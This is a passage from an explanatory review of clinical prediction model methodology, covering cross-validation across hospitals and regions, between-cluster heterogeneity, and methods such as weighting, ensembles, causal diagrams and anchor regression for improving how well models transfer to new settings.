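| Calibration-in-the-large | −0.19 to 0.15 | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) | 0.00 |

Discrimination and the calibration slope barely varied between regions, but baseline risk did vary. The model overestimated risk in Scotland and South West England (both −0.19) and underestimated it in Wales (0.15). A patient with a predicted risk of 43% had a true risk of about 38% in Scotland and 47% in Wales. Data from London alone would not have revealed these differences.

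The regional results suggest a τ of about 0.12 for calibration-in-the-large, which gives a prediction interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.3. In another similar region, the patient with a predicted risk of 43% might therefore have a true risk from about 36% to 50%.

Gupta and colleagues selected the predictors using all eight regions and re-estimated only the coefficients in each round. TRIPOD-Cluster warns against this shortcut. The effect is probably small with so many patients, and the results were similar in London, whose data they did not use to select the predictors.

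A more serious limit is that every region is in Britain. The hospitals belonged to similar health services, filled in the same form and treated their patients in the same months of 2020. Admission to intensive care is part of the outcome, so a country with more intensive care beds might record more deterioration among equally ill patients. Comparing British regions cannot show how large this effect would be, and Gupta and colleagues recommend testing the model abroad before anyone uses it there. A model for a similar outcome, developed in Wuhan, performed badly in the same London patients, with a c statistic of 0.67 and a calibration slope of only 0.13, though overfitting may explain part of this.

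### Do more complex models transfer less well?

Developers can also use the procedure to choose between models. Takada, Nijman and colleagues (2021), in *Internal-external cross-validation helped to evaluate the generalizability of prediction models*, compared eight models for predicting heart failure. Their data covered 871,687 people aged 55 or over, of whom 43,987 developed heart failure. They left out each of 225 English general practices in turn. The simplest model used age, sex, smoking and ethnicity. Others added neighbourhood deprivation, body mass index, creatinine and cholesterol, and some also allowed curved relations and interactions between predictors. They fitted half of the models with a penalty that shrinks coefficients.

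The table gives four of the eight, with 95% prediction intervals for a new practice in brackets.

| Model | c statistic | Observed ÷ expected cases at 5 years | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four predictors | 0.79 (0.74 to 0.84) | 0.96 (0.60 to 1.53) | 1.02 (0.84 to 1.21) |
| Eight predictors | 0.81 (0.76 to 0.85) | 0.95 (0.64 to 1.41) | 1.02 (0.83 to 1.21) |
| Eight, with curves and interactions | 0.81 (0.74 to 0.86) | 0.94 (0.57 to 1.53) | 0.99 (0.79 to 1.19) |
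| The same, with shrinkage | 0.81 (0.75 to 0.85) | 0.95 (0.66 to 1.39) | 1.08 (0.89 to 1.26) |

Nonlinear terms and interactions did not improve discrimination. The additional predictors made the c statistic vary slightly more between practices, but made the ratio of observed to expected cases vary less (τ fell from 0.24 to 0.20). Takada and colleagues conclude that the additional predictors made performance vary slightly more, which makes the case against those predictors seem stronger than it is.

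The choice of model mattered less than the differences between practices. If the eight-predictor model predicted 100 cases of heart failure, a new practice might have 64 or 141. Takada and colleagues conclude that local adjustment may be unavoidable however much data the developers have.

Their comparison may have favoured simple models. Between 60% and 72% of people had no recorded value for smoking, body mass index, creatinine or cholesterol, and the method used to fill in these values assumed straight-line relations without interactions. A second dataset, of 16,280 stroke patients in 14 countries, had far fewer missing values and gave similar results. In bootstrapping, the models with more predictors performed better, with c statistics ranging from 0.65 to 0.70. Leaving out countries showed that the extra predictors also made discrimination vary more between countries.

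### When performance falls in the omitted clusters

Average performance held up in the covid-19 and heart failure studies, but it does not always do so. *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 328 people on long-term haemodialysis at four centres in Guangdong, China. Of these, 256 had the outcome, a mismatch between the medicines doctors had prescribed and the ones patients were taking. The predictors were urban or rural residence, income and a score for beliefs about medicines.

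The c statistic was 0.72 in the development data and 0.70 after bootstrapping, so overfitting seemed slight. When Lin and colleagues left out each centre in turn, the c statistic fell to 0.60 and the calibration slope was 0.36. Bootstrapping could not have revealed this drop, because it resamples patients from all four centres together. Income and beliefs may relate to medicine-taking differently at different centres.

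The size of the problem is uncertain because only 72 patients had no mismatch, or about 18 per centre. With so few patients, a c statistic of 0.60 at one centre would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.74. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model needs independent validation, and perhaps recalibration, before clinical use.

*Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models*, a 2026 study of respiratory infections at seven hospitals in Sichuan, reported a similar fall. The c statistic, averaged across pathogens, was 0.77 in internal validation and 0.68 in the omitted hospitals. Small numbers are a less likely explanation here, because each hospital contributed about 3,000 samples.

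### What developers can do about heterogeneity

The best response depends on which measure varies. If calibration-in-the-large varies while the slope and c statistic are steady, as in the covid-19 study, the model mainly needs local intercepts:

log odds for a patient in cluster j = aⱼ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each cluster has its own intercept aⱼ, but all clusters share the coefficients b₁, b₂ and so on. Developers can estimate the intercepts separately, or assume that they follow a normal distribution, which pulls the estimates for small clusters towards the average. Riley and colleagues describe a breast cancer survival model whose calibration slope had a prediction interval of 0.41 to 1.58 across eight countries. Re-estimating the baseline death rate in each country, without changing the coefficients, narrowed the interval to 0.93 to 1.08.

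The model has no intercept for a hospital outside the dataset. The hospital can start with the average intercept, or estimate its own if it has enough local outcomes. With 100 patients like those in the covid-19 study, the standard error of the correction would be about 0.2. That is larger than the τ of 0.12 between regions, so if a new hospital differed from the average by no more than a typical region does, correcting the intercept would usually make the predictions worse. With 1,000 patients, the standard error would be about 0.07, and the correction would be worth making.

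TRIPOD-Cluster recommends that authors state how they calculated the predictions they tested, because the choice of intercept affects calibration. If a team uses the omitted cluster's outcomes to set that cluster's intercept, the results measure the model's performance after local recalibration, not its performance in a new cluster before recalibration. Gupta and colleagues ran the analysis both ways and found that regional intercepts improved calibration slightly.

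When coefficients vary between clusters, local intercepts are not enough. Developers can check whether the clusters measure a predictor in the same way, and redefine or drop it if they do not. In the chest-pain model T-MACS, for instance, sweating observed by a doctor and sweating reported by a patient are in effect two predictors. Lin and colleagues found that the choice of blood tests depended strongly on the centre, and left laboratory results out of their main model.

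Dropping a predictor can make a model more consistent but less accurate on average. Debray and colleagues advise limiting heterogeneity while keeping overall performance high enough, and note that no formal guidance exists on how to do this. *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies* (de Jong, Moons and colleagues, 2021) proposes a stepwise selection method that penalises heterogeneity.

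Developers can also narrow the target population. *Developing and validating risk prediction models in an individual participant data meta-analysis* suggests that very poor performance in an omitted study may justify excluding that study's population. The team needs an exclusion criterion that a doctor could apply in advance, such as "not for infections caught in hospital". Dropping clusters just because they gave bad results is misleading. In the earlier example, removing the hospitals with slopes of 0.74 and 1.26 would shrink the prediction interval from 0.60–1.40 to 0.74–1.26, but the model would be no more reliable in a new hospital.

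After any of these changes, the team should run the whole procedure again. The new results will still be somewhat optimistic, because the team used the same clusters to decide what to change.

### Subgroups and calendar time

A model can be well calibrated in every hospital and still be miscalibrated for some groups of patients within each. Riley and colleagues compared QRISK2 with the older Framingham risk score in 1.1 million British women. Both predicted almost the right total number of cardiovascular events, with ratios of expected to observed events of 1.01 and 1.03. QRISK2 was accurate at all ages, but Framingham overestimated risk between the ages of 40 and 64 and underestimated it between 70 and 74, and these errors largely cancelled out in the total.

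Developers can check the predictions for omitted clusters in the same way within groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity or any other characteristic that matters for care. Gupta and colleagues did this in London for patients who had caught covid-19 in hospital. Calibration-in-the-large was 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.53), so the odds of deterioration were about 1.4 times as high as predicted, even though the model includes hospital-acquired infection as a predictor.

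Calendar time needs a different design. If developers treated years as clusters and left out 2015, they would be fitting the model partly to patients treated in later years, which is impossible in real use. A more realistic approach is to build the model from records up to the end of one year, test it on the next, and repeat this one year later each time. A steady trend in calibration is more worrying than scatter between years, because a prediction interval allows for scatter but not for a trend that continues. Collins and colleagues mention one remedy, temporal recalibration, which estimates the coefficients from all years but the baseline risk from only the most recent ones.

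The covid-19 model later passed a test of this kind. *Prospective validation of the 4C prognostic models for adults hospitalised with COVID-19* applied it to 76,588 patients recruited at British hospitals between August 2020 and February 2021. The proportion who deteriorated had fallen from 43% to 37%, but the calibration slope was 1.00 and calibration-in-the-large was −0.04, so the model did not need updating.

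### Few, small or similar clusters

Prediction intervals become very wide when there are few clusters. The table repeats the worked example with the same τ (0.15) and standard error in each hospital (0.08).

| Hospitals | Multiplier t | 95% prediction interval for the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 | −1.28 to 3.28 |
| 4 | 4.30 | 0.26 to 1.74 |
| 8 | 2.45 | 0.60 to 1.40 |
| 20 | 2.10 | 0.67 to 1.33 |
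| 80 | 1.99 | 0.70 to 1.30 |

*Developing clinical prediction models* cites HIV models whose developers left out Côte d'Ivoire, South Africa and Malawi in turn. Such results can show that a model failed in one country, but three countries are too few to give a useful interval for its performance in a fourth. Beyond about 20 clusters, such as hospitals, the interval hardly narrows, because most of its width comes from real differences between them.

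Small clusters give unreliable results. In *Diagnostic prediction of ulcerative colitis using simplified endoscopic features*, one of the four omitted hospitals had 54 patients, only seven of whom had the disease. A c statistic of 0.70 in that hospital would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.93. In *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction*, the c statistic and calibration slope were consistent across hospitals, but I² for calibration-in-the-large was 83%, mainly because of one hospital with few patients. Omitting a large cluster may leave too few data to build a good model, in which case poor results would reflect overfitting more than a failure to transfer.

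Developers can merge small hospitals into regions, but averaging over many hospitals hides the differences between them. Gupta and colleagues combined 260 hospitals into nine regions, so the consistency of their results is stronger evidence that their model would generalise to another British region than to a single British hospital.

Similar clusters are harder to notice because they produce reassuringly narrow intervals. The seven Sichuan hospitals shared a province, a surveillance protocol and a laboratory workflow, so the study describes its validation as only "quasi-external". Debray and colleagues suggest checking for similarity with a membership model like the one described earlier. If the membership model can hardly distinguish the clusters, they have much the same case mix, and leaving them out one at a time does little to test how well the prediction model would perform in different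 patients.

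## Can a model be built to work in more places?

Internal-external cross-validation measures how well a model would perform in a new cluster, but does not improve that performance. Other methods are meant to improve performance in new places by changing which records, weights or predictors developers use to build the model.

Ploddi and colleagues searched four databases for such methods in August 2023. They found 1,761 articles, read 172 in full and included 18. They excluded methods that adjust a finished model to a new place, and methods for images or free text. Their search missed one of the five papers they had used to design it, so their list is probably incomplete. They divide the methods into data-driven ones, which use only patients' records, and knowledge-driven ones, which also use what researchers know about causes and effects. Most of the methods take one of three approaches.

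| Approach | What developers need | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Varied data | Records from several places, which need not include the target | The new place differs from these places no more than they differ from each other |
| Weighting | Predictors, but not outcomes, from the target population | Patients with the same predictor values have the same risk in both populations |
| Causal knowledge | A diagram of what causes what | The diagram is correct |

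### Choosing predictors that work consistently

If a predictor's effect differs between hospitals, a single coefficient will be wrong in many of them. De Jong and colleagues give an example from 11 studies of patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis. A history of cancer multiplied the odds of a clot by 1.3 in one study and by 5.4 in another. Some of that range is due to chance, but the 95% prediction interval for the odds ratio in a new study was still 1.1 to 6.6.

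Their stepwise method favours predictors that work about equally well everywhere:

1. Start with no predictors, or with a few that earlier research has established.
2. Add one candidate predictor, run internal-external cross-validation, and record the model's error in each omitted cluster. Do the same for every other candidate.
3. Give each candidate a score: λ × average error + (1 − λ) × τ, where τ is the standard deviation of the true error between clusters.
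4. Keep the candidate with the lowest score, and repeat until no addition lowers the score further.
5. Fit the final model to all the clusters.

The developers choose λ in advance, from 1, where only average error counts, to 0, where only consistency counts. Suppose that adding a blood test gives an average error of 0.10 with a τ of 0.03, while adding age gives an average error of 0.12 with a τ of 0.005. With λ = 1, the developers would add the blood test because its average error is lower. With λ = ½, they would add age because its score is 0.0625, compared with 0.065 for the blood test.

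De Jong and colleagues tried several values of λ and measured error with the Brier score. They used the thrombosis studies and 20 cohorts from a simulated dataset that imitates real patients, some of whom had atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). The brackets in the table contain 95% prediction intervals for a new cluster.

| Model | c statistic | Calibration slope | Calibration-in-the-large |
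|---|---|---|---|
| Thrombosis, three fixed predictors | 0.68 (0.60 to 0.75) | 1.00 (0.53 to 1.46) | 0.03 (−1.22 to 1.27) |
| Thrombosis, λ = 1 | 0.81 (0.70 to 0.89) | 0.92 (0.59 to 1.26) | −0.06 (−1.47 to 1.35) |
| Thrombosis, λ = ½ | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.88) | 0.85 (0.48 to 1.22) | 0.16 (−1.27 to 1.60) |
| Atrial fibrillation, λ = 1 | 0.62 (0.46 to 0.75) | 0.98 (−0.24 to 2.20) | 0.04 (−1.25 to 1.34) |
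| Atrial fibrillation, λ = 0 | 0.58 (0.51 to 0.65) | 0.98 (0.03 to 1.94) | 0.00 (−1.28 to 1.28) |

In the thrombosis data, most of the improvement came from having more predictors to choose from, especially D-dimer. Penalising inconsistency made the c statistic slightly less variable but made the calibration slope worse on average and slightly more variable. This can happen because the method penalises variation in the Brier score, which combines discrimination and calibration.

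The atrial fibrillation data show a clearer trade-off. When consistency was the only criterion, the lower end of the interval for the c statistic rose from 0.46 to 0.51, so the model was less likely to rank patients worse than chance. But the average c statistic fell to 0.58, too low to be of much use to a doctor.

Calibration-in-the-large varied widely whatever the value of λ. For the thrombosis model with λ = 1, a patient with a predicted risk of 20% could have a true risk anywhere from about 5% to 49% in a new population. De Jong and colleagues do not expect their method to solve this, and advise developers to plan to update the intercept locally. Selecting predictors can reduce differences in baseline risk only if some candidates explain those differences.

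D-dimer contributed most to discrimination, but its coefficient varied because the studies had measured it in different ways. A strict penalty might remove this most useful predictor, when it would be better for hospitals to measure it in the same way. The method also needs many clusters, because no available technique estimates τ reliably with fewer than ten.

### Averaging models from several databases

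Privacy rules often prevent researchers from pooling patients' records, but they can usually share a finished model. Reps, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Learning patient-level prediction models across multiple healthcare databases*, tested whether combining separately built models into an ensemble improves performance in a new database. They used five large US databases of people starting treatment for depression, whose average age ranged from 35 to 75 across the databases. In each database they built 21 logistic models, each predicting a different outcome within a year, such as stroke or fracture. They then left out one database at a time, combined the models from the other four, and tested the ensemble in the omitted one.

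The simplest ensemble averages the four models' predicted risks for each patient. Its c statistics in the omitted database were close to those of a model built in that database, and generally higher and more consistent than those of the individual models. Giving more weight to models with better discrimination, or to databases with more similar patients, did no better than the simple average.

Calibration was poor for both the single models and these ensembles. Averaging can cancel out errors that differ between models, but it cannot correct an error they all share. Suppose the four models predict risks of 2%, 3%, 3% and 4% for a patient. The average is 3%, and no weighted average can exceed 4%. If the true risk is 6% because the outcome is more common in the new database, any weighted average of the four will underestimate it.

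One type of ensemble was well calibrated because it used outcomes from the omitted database to learn how much weight to give each model, which in effect recalibrated the predictions. This worked when Reps and colleagues used all the outcomes available there, but with only 1,000 or 10,000 patients, the ensemble generally discriminated worse than a single model from elsewhere. Many of the outcomes affected fewer than 1% of patients, so a sample of 1,000 would often have included fewer than ten cases. A hospital that knows only how common the outcome is among its patients could instead adjust the intercept of a simple average of the models' predictions.

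All five databases were American and four consisted of insurance claims, so the study does not show how well an ensemble would work in another country's health system.

### Weighting patients to resemble the target population

When developers know where a model will be used, they can give more weight to the development patients who most resemble the people there. The aim is to minimise the model's average error in the target population. Let P_T(x) and P_D(x) be the case mix of the target and development populations. If patients with the same predictor values x have the same risk in both populations, then for any given model they also have the same average error, e(x), and

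average error in the target population = Σ P_T(x) e(x) = Σ P_D(x) × [P_T(x) / P_D(x)] × e(x)

The last expression averages over development patients, weighting each by w(x) = P_T(x) / P_D(x). A patient whose combination of predictor values is three times as common in the target population as in the development population counts three times.

With many predictors, it is difficult to estimate how common each combination is. Steingrimsson and colleagues instead pool the two samples and fit a model that predicts which population each patient came from, like the membership model described earlier. By Bayes' theorem,

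odds of coming from the target sample, given x = w(x) × (number of target patients ÷ number of development patients)

The ratio of sample sizes is the same for everyone, so it doesn't affect the fitted model, and developers can use the odds alone as weights. Statisticians call these inverse-odds weights because they are the inverse of the odds of coming from the development sample.

Suppose a team has 1,000 development patients and knows the ages, but not the outcomes, of 1,000 patients in the target hospital.

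| | Under 65 | 65 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Development patients | 800 | 200 |
| Target patients | 400 | 600 |
| Weight (target ÷ development) | 0.5 | 3 |
| True risk in both populations | 5% | 20% |

If the model includes age group, it predicts 5% for younger patients and 20% for older ones with or without the weights, because everyone in the same age group has the same weight. If the model leaves out age, it gives everyone the average risk. Without weights that is 8%, the average in the development data. With weights it is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20%, or 14%, which is the correct average for the target hospital. The weighted model without age still overestimates the risk of younger patients and underestimates the risk of older ones.

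Weighting therefore helps mainly when the model has the wrong form or lacks a predictor. In the simulation by Steingrimsson and colleagues described earlier, weighting improved a straight-line model but not a model with the correct curve. The weighted line followed the true curve more closely at predictor values common in the target population, and less closely elsewhere.

Weighting reduces precision. In the two-group example, the weighted sample is only as informative as an unweighted sample of 500. If the model already has the right form, weighting has no benefit to offset this loss.

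Weights can be more useful for testing a model than for fitting it. In the same simulation, the correct curve had an average squared error of 22.5 in test data from the development population, but 45.8 in the target population, where outcomes were more scattered. Weighting the test data gave an estimate of 45.8, matching the error in the target population. Steingrimsson and colleagues advise developers to use the weights in cross-validation too when choosing between models, because the model that does best in the development population may not do best in the target.

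### When weighting fails

Suppose the risk for older patients in the target hospital is 30% instead of 20%, perhaps because they are frailer. The average risk there would be 20%, but the weighted model would still predict 14%. The team could not detect this error because it has no outcome data from the hospital.

Weighting also fails if the target population includes kinds of patient missing from the development data. If the development sample contained nobody over 65, there would be no older patients to weight. If it contained two, each would have a weight of 300, and the model would depend heavily on their outcomes.

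Ploddi and colleagues go further and doubt that weighting offers any benefit when the two populations do not overlap. Their doubt is justified if the populations share no predictor values. But two hospitals can have entirely different patients and still both treat 70-year-olds with high blood pressure. Steingrimsson and colleagues designed their method for separate populations of this kind.

Ren, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, tested weighting in 52,237 stays at four Boston hospitals. They built models at each hospital to predict readmission within 30 days and applied them at the other three. They measured performance partly by the F1-score, which combines the share of readmissions that a model detects with the share of its alerts that are correct. The average F1-score was 0.661 at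 the hospital where a model was built and 0.616 at the others. Inverse-odds weights barely improved performance and made some results worse.

The predictors' coefficients differed between hospitals, which may explain this. At Massachusetts General Hospital, patients who stayed ten days longer had 17% lower odds of readmission, while at Brigham and Women's Hospital they had 14% higher odds. Anxiety was associated with lower odds at Massachusetts General but slightly higher odds at McLean, a psychiatric hospital. These differences arose within one health system in one city. Ren and colleagues suspect that the hospitals' patients differed in how ill they were and in what other illnesses they had, in ways the predictors did not capture.

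This was a hard test for weighting because even the local models had c statistics of no more than about 0.6 at three of the four hospitals, which left little performance to recover. The study also did not report calibration, which the two-group example suggests weighting would improve. Ploddi and colleagues describe a more favourable study of sepsis, by Gao and colleagues, in which weighting consistently improved the c statistic but not always the Brier score.

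### Giving more weight to small groups

Developers can also use weights to give a small group in their data more influence on the model, even without a particular hospital in mind. If 900 patients belong to one group and 100 to another, weights of 0.56 and 5 make the two groups count equally. Oversampling has much the same effect. Some developers instead add synthetic patients to the smaller group, using SMOTE or a neural network trained to generate records that resemble those of real patients.

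*Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (Kumar and Rose, 2026) compared these methods in simulations with two groups and 5,000 development patients. When the predictors had the same effects in both groups, all the methods only added noise. When the effects differed, weighting, oversampling and SMOTE raised the c statistic in the smaller group, but the neural network helped much less.

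The explanation is the same as in the two-group example. The models did not include group membership as a predictor. If the predictors work differently in the two groups, a single formula has to be a compromise, and weighting moves it towards the smaller group, which may make predictions worse for the larger one. If the predictors work the same way in both groups, one formula suits everyone.

Kumar and Rose also tried the methods on models that predict death in hospital among patients with heart failure, using records from Boston and Stanford. The effect on fairness again depended on the algorithm and on how similar the new patients were to those in the development data, so a method that helped one model might not help another.

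### Weighting towards a meta-analysis

Developers often do not know where a model will be used, or have no data from there. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses published results in place of such data. The patients had surgery at six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. The models predicted whether the cancer would return within five years.

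Outcomes differed widely between these hospitals. Among patients treated by surgery alone, 22% at Johns Hopkins Hospital were alive without a recurrence after five years, compared with 62% in Graz, Austria. When Bertsimas and colleagues applied models from Johns Hopkins in Graz, the predicted risks were wrong by almost 35 percentage points on average. In Rotterdam and Yokohama, where outcomes were similar to those at Johns Hopkins, the error was below 10 points.

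The weighting method has five steps:

1. Fit a first model at one hospital and calculate each patient's predicted risk of recurrence.
2. Divide the patients into eight bands of predicted risk.
3. Take the mean and standard deviation of recurrence from a meta-analysis, assume that risk follows a normal distribution, and calculate what share of patients in general should fall into each band.
4. Give each patient a weight equal to the expected share of their band divided by its actual share. If 10% of the hospital's patients are in the top band and the expected share is 20%, each of them has a weight of 2.
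5. Fit the final model with these weights.

Bertsimas and colleagues built models from ten groups of patients, five treated by surgery alone and five by surgery and chemotherapy. Weighting improved average calibration at the other hospitals for seven of the ten, by about 5% to more than 50%. The improvement was largest where the unweighted models had done worst. Discrimination hardly changed. A version that also matched the distribution of each predictor usually did worse, partly because the published studies had reported the predictors inconsistently.

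The method is meant to correct differences in risk between patients with the same predictor values, but it probably cannot. Such patients have the same predicted risk, so they are in the same band and get the same weight, regardless of their outcomes. The weights therefore change only the case mix. The gains probably arose because the models had the wrong form or lacked important predictors, as in the two-group example. The weights also depend on how well the meta-analysis represents the target population. If it describes patients from specialist centres, the model will fit those patients more closely and perhaps fit patients in an ordinary hospital less closely.

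### Using a diagram of causes

Knowledge-driven methods try to identify in advance which relations will hold in a new population. One tool is a selection diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and an extra symbol marks whatever differs between populations. Ploddi and colleagues illustrate it with cardiovascular disease, smoking and statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol. A similar diagram, with cholesterol in place of smoking, has four arrows:

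- from cholesterol to cardiovascular disease, because high cholesterol raises the risk
- from cholesterol to statins, because doctors prescribe statins to people with high cholesterol
- from statins to cardiovascular disease, because statins lower the risk
- from the general practice to statins, because practices have different prescribing habits.

A set of predictors can be carried over to another practice if knowing which practice a patient attends would not change our estimate of their risk once we know their values for those predictors. Cholesterol and statin use together meet this condition, because the practice affects the disease only through statins, but statin use alone does not.

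To see why, suppose that half the patients in each practice have high cholesterol. Their risk is 20% without statins and 10% with them. For everyone else it is 10% without statins and 5% with them. Practice A prescribes statins to 90% of patients with high cholesterol and 10% of the others, while practice B prescribes them to half of each group. If the model leaves out cholesterol, the risks it has to estimate are:

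| | Practice A | Practice B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients on statins | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| Patients not on statins | 11% | 15% |

A model built in practice A would underestimate the risk for untreated patients in practice B by 4 percentage points. Statins have the same effect in both practices, but being on statins is a stronger sign of high cholesterol in practice A. If the model also included cholesterol, all four risks would be the same in both practices.

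If doctors will not have a cholesterol result when they use the model, the developers could leave out statins too. The model would then give everyone a risk of 10.25%, only 1 percentage point below the average in practice B, but it could not show which patients are at higher risk.

Subbaswamy and colleagues, whose work Ploddi and colleagues review, propose graph surgery, a method that keeps the predictor but removes the influence of local habits. In this example, it would estimate the risks if doctors ignored cholesterol when prescribing statins, which are 7.5% with statins and 15% without. Developers need cholesterol results in their own data to calculate these risks, but doctors do not need them to use the model. The estimates do not depend on how either practice prescribes. They match the true risks in practice B but would be wrong by 2 and 4 percentage points in practice A, where prescribing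 depends on cholesterol. Graph surgery was more stable than ordinary regression in simulations and in data on bicycle hire, but neither test shows how well it would work for patients.

All these methods depend on the diagram being correct. If practice B also had patients with worse diets, and diet was not in the model, there would be another route from the practice to the disease, so cholesterol and statins together would not be enough. Developers can check some of the diagram's assumptions if they have data from several places, but they cannot check them for a place where they have no outcome data.

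### Shortcut features

A shortcut feature is a predictor that is associated with the outcome only because of something specific to a site. Ploddi and colleagues give the example of a hospital's watermark on its electrocardiograms. If one hospital treats more people with heart disease than another, an algorithm trained on recordings from both can use the watermark to predict heart disease. The watermark would be useless in a third hospital. The hip fracture model described earlier had a similar problem because it relied on signs such as the type of scanner.

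Pooling data from several hospitals can create shortcuts as well as weaken them. If a hospital puts the same watermark on every recording, the watermark cannot help to predict disease within that hospital. It becomes predictive only when the data include hospitals with different rates of disease. Developers can remove the shortcuts they recognise before they fit the model. Leaving each hospital out of the fitting in turn, then testing the model on it, may reveal others, because a model that relies on a watermark should do worse where the watermark is missing.

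### Why choosing causes suits prognosis better than diagnosis

In another paper covered by the review, Piccininni and colleagues recommend using only direct causes of the outcome as predictors. Like van Amsterdam, they reason that the probability of an outcome given its causes stays the same across populations.

This rule suits many prognostic models. Age, smoking and blood pressure help to cause cardiovascular disease, and they are measured years before it occurs. A model that includes smoking loses little predictive accuracy by leaving out a consequence of smoking, such as yellow fingertips.

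The rule has limits even in prognosis. Like the cancer biomarker described earlier, a true cause can need a different coefficient in another hospital if the model leaves out an interaction. Datasets also lack many causes, and a marker that is not a cause may be the best available substitute for a missing cause.

The rule of keeping only causes as predictors does not work for most diagnostic models. In T-MACS, raised troponin, sweating and vomiting are effects of a heart attack. If the developers had followed the rule, they would have been left with risk factors such as age and smoking, which do little to distinguish a heart attack from a strained muscle in someone who already has chest pain.

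Developers of a diagnostic model can instead keep the findings and adjust the intercept to the local frequency of the disease, as in the earlier comparison of general practice and hospital. This works as long as referral has not changed how common the findings are among people with the disease and among people without it.

Other conditions can complicate this. Someone with suspected lung cancer may also have heart disease, because smoking causes both, and heart disease may produce some of the same symptoms. Ploddi and colleagues describe work by Neto on removing the influence of such a condition from the predictors. Neto found that development data alone were not enough to do this when patients had entered the two samples in different ways, and concluded that developers also need data from the target population.

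### Comparisons with simpler models

Ploddi and colleagues think the most important gap is the lack of tests that compare these methods in simulated and real data, with different kinds of change between populations. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) report in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* that earlier large studies often found that machine learning methods for this purpose did no better than simple baselines, including in intensive care.

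Londschien and colleagues tested a method that combines varied data with an idea from causal research. They expect causal relations, such as a drug's effect on blood pressure, to be stable, and other relations to change with local policy. For example, patients who receive a drug that raises blood pressure are more likely to die, because doctors give it to the sickest patients. The strength of this link between the drug and death depends on when doctors choose to use it.

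Their method, anchor regression, does not require a full diagram. It looks for a formula whose errors average out to about zero in every database, by minimising

Σ over databases [ sum of squared errors + (γ − 1) × n × (average error)² ]

Here n is the number of observations in the database. With γ = 1 this is ordinary regression. A larger γ penalises a model more heavily for predicting too high in one database and too low in another. In theory, fitting a linear model this way protects it against changes that are similar in kind to the differences between the development databases but larger. Londschien and colleagues also built a version with decision trees, which can fit curved relationships and interactions but has no such guarantee.

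They applied both versions to nine intensive care databases from three continents, covering 400,000 patients. The models predicted circulatory failure, kidney injury and two related blood tests. For the main tests, they set aside three databases that differed most from the others: one from hospitals around Chicago with sparser records, one from a Chinese children's hospital, and one of Chinese patients with suspected infections. Anchor regression improved performance in new databases, especially in those least like the others.

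This is more encouraging than the weighting results from Boston, and the development data may explain the difference. Ren and colleagues built each model from a single hospital's data, which could not show which relations varied between hospitals. Anchor regression uses the differences between several databases to identify those relations. It should help less when the new hospital differs from the development databases in a way that they do not differ from each other.

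Londschien and colleagues also examined how the value of outside data changes as a new hospital collects its own. With very few local patients, a model built from outside data worked best unchanged. With more, refitting that model to the local data worked better. Once the hospital had enough patients, a model built from its own records did best, and the outside data added nothing.

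## Should generalisability be examined during development or afterwards?

Developers have three reasons to examine generalisability while they are still building a model. They can still change almost everything about it, later tests by other people often never happen, and repairing a model hospital by hospital is expensive. These reasons apply only if someone wants to use the model beyond the development population, or if it is likely to end up there anyway. A hospital with enough records of its own may do best with its own model, as Londschien and colleagues found in intensive care.

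### What developers can still change

A team that finds uneven performance before release can drop a predictor, define it more precisely, add data from a type of hospital missing from the sample, or narrow the target population. After release, a hospital usually has only the published formula and its own records. It can correct the intercept and, with more data, the slope.

If the T-MACS developers had seen records of both observed and reported sweating during development, they could have specified which one the model needed. Instead, the ambiguity emerged only in later tests in Brisbane and Christchurch.

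Developers can also make such changes after a model's release. Epic brought out a different sepsis model in 2022, after the critical evaluation in Michigan. But many hospitals were already using the first version by then, so the delay affected patients.

### How many models does anyone test elsewhere?

Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025), in *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, screened a random sample of 10,660 articles from 1995 to 2020. They estimate by extrapolation that nearly 250,000 articles presenting new models had appeared by 2024. Of the 109 articles in the sample that developed a regression model, 14 (12.8%) included an external validation, close to the 13.9% that Alpers and Westphal found among abstracts from 2025.

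Reviews of narrower groups of models give a wide range of figures:

- **Gestational diabetes.** Researchers had externally validated 12 of 103 models (12%), according to *Prediction Models for Maternal and Offspring Short‐ and Long‐Term Outcomes*. For nine of the 12, they used patients from the same centre in a different period. No independent team had tested any of them.
- **Models for yes-or-no outcomes from 2020.** In *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, 19 of 119 development studies (16%) included an external validation.
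- **Kidney injury in intensive care.** *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* puts the figure at one third of studies, most of which used public databases. The c statistic often fell by 0.05 to 0.1.
- **The end of life in advanced cancer.** The figure in *End-of-life prognostic models in advanced cancer* is 35 models, or 46%. Eleven of these appeared in the review only because someone had validated them, which raises the percentage. One model, the Palliative Prognostic Index, had 16 external validation studies.

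The 12.8% and the 16% count only tests published in the same paper as the model. The best figure for later tests is an old one cited by Arshi and colleagues, from a study in which 127 models developed before 2010 had a 16% chance of external validation within five years. Reviews can also undercount tests. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* covered only tests on existing routine data, and acknowledges that the true proportion may be higher because it left out prospective studies.

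A low rate of testing is not always a problem, since few people need another cardiovascular model tested when hundreds already exist. It would be more useful to know how many of the models doctors use have been tested, but these reviews do not report this.

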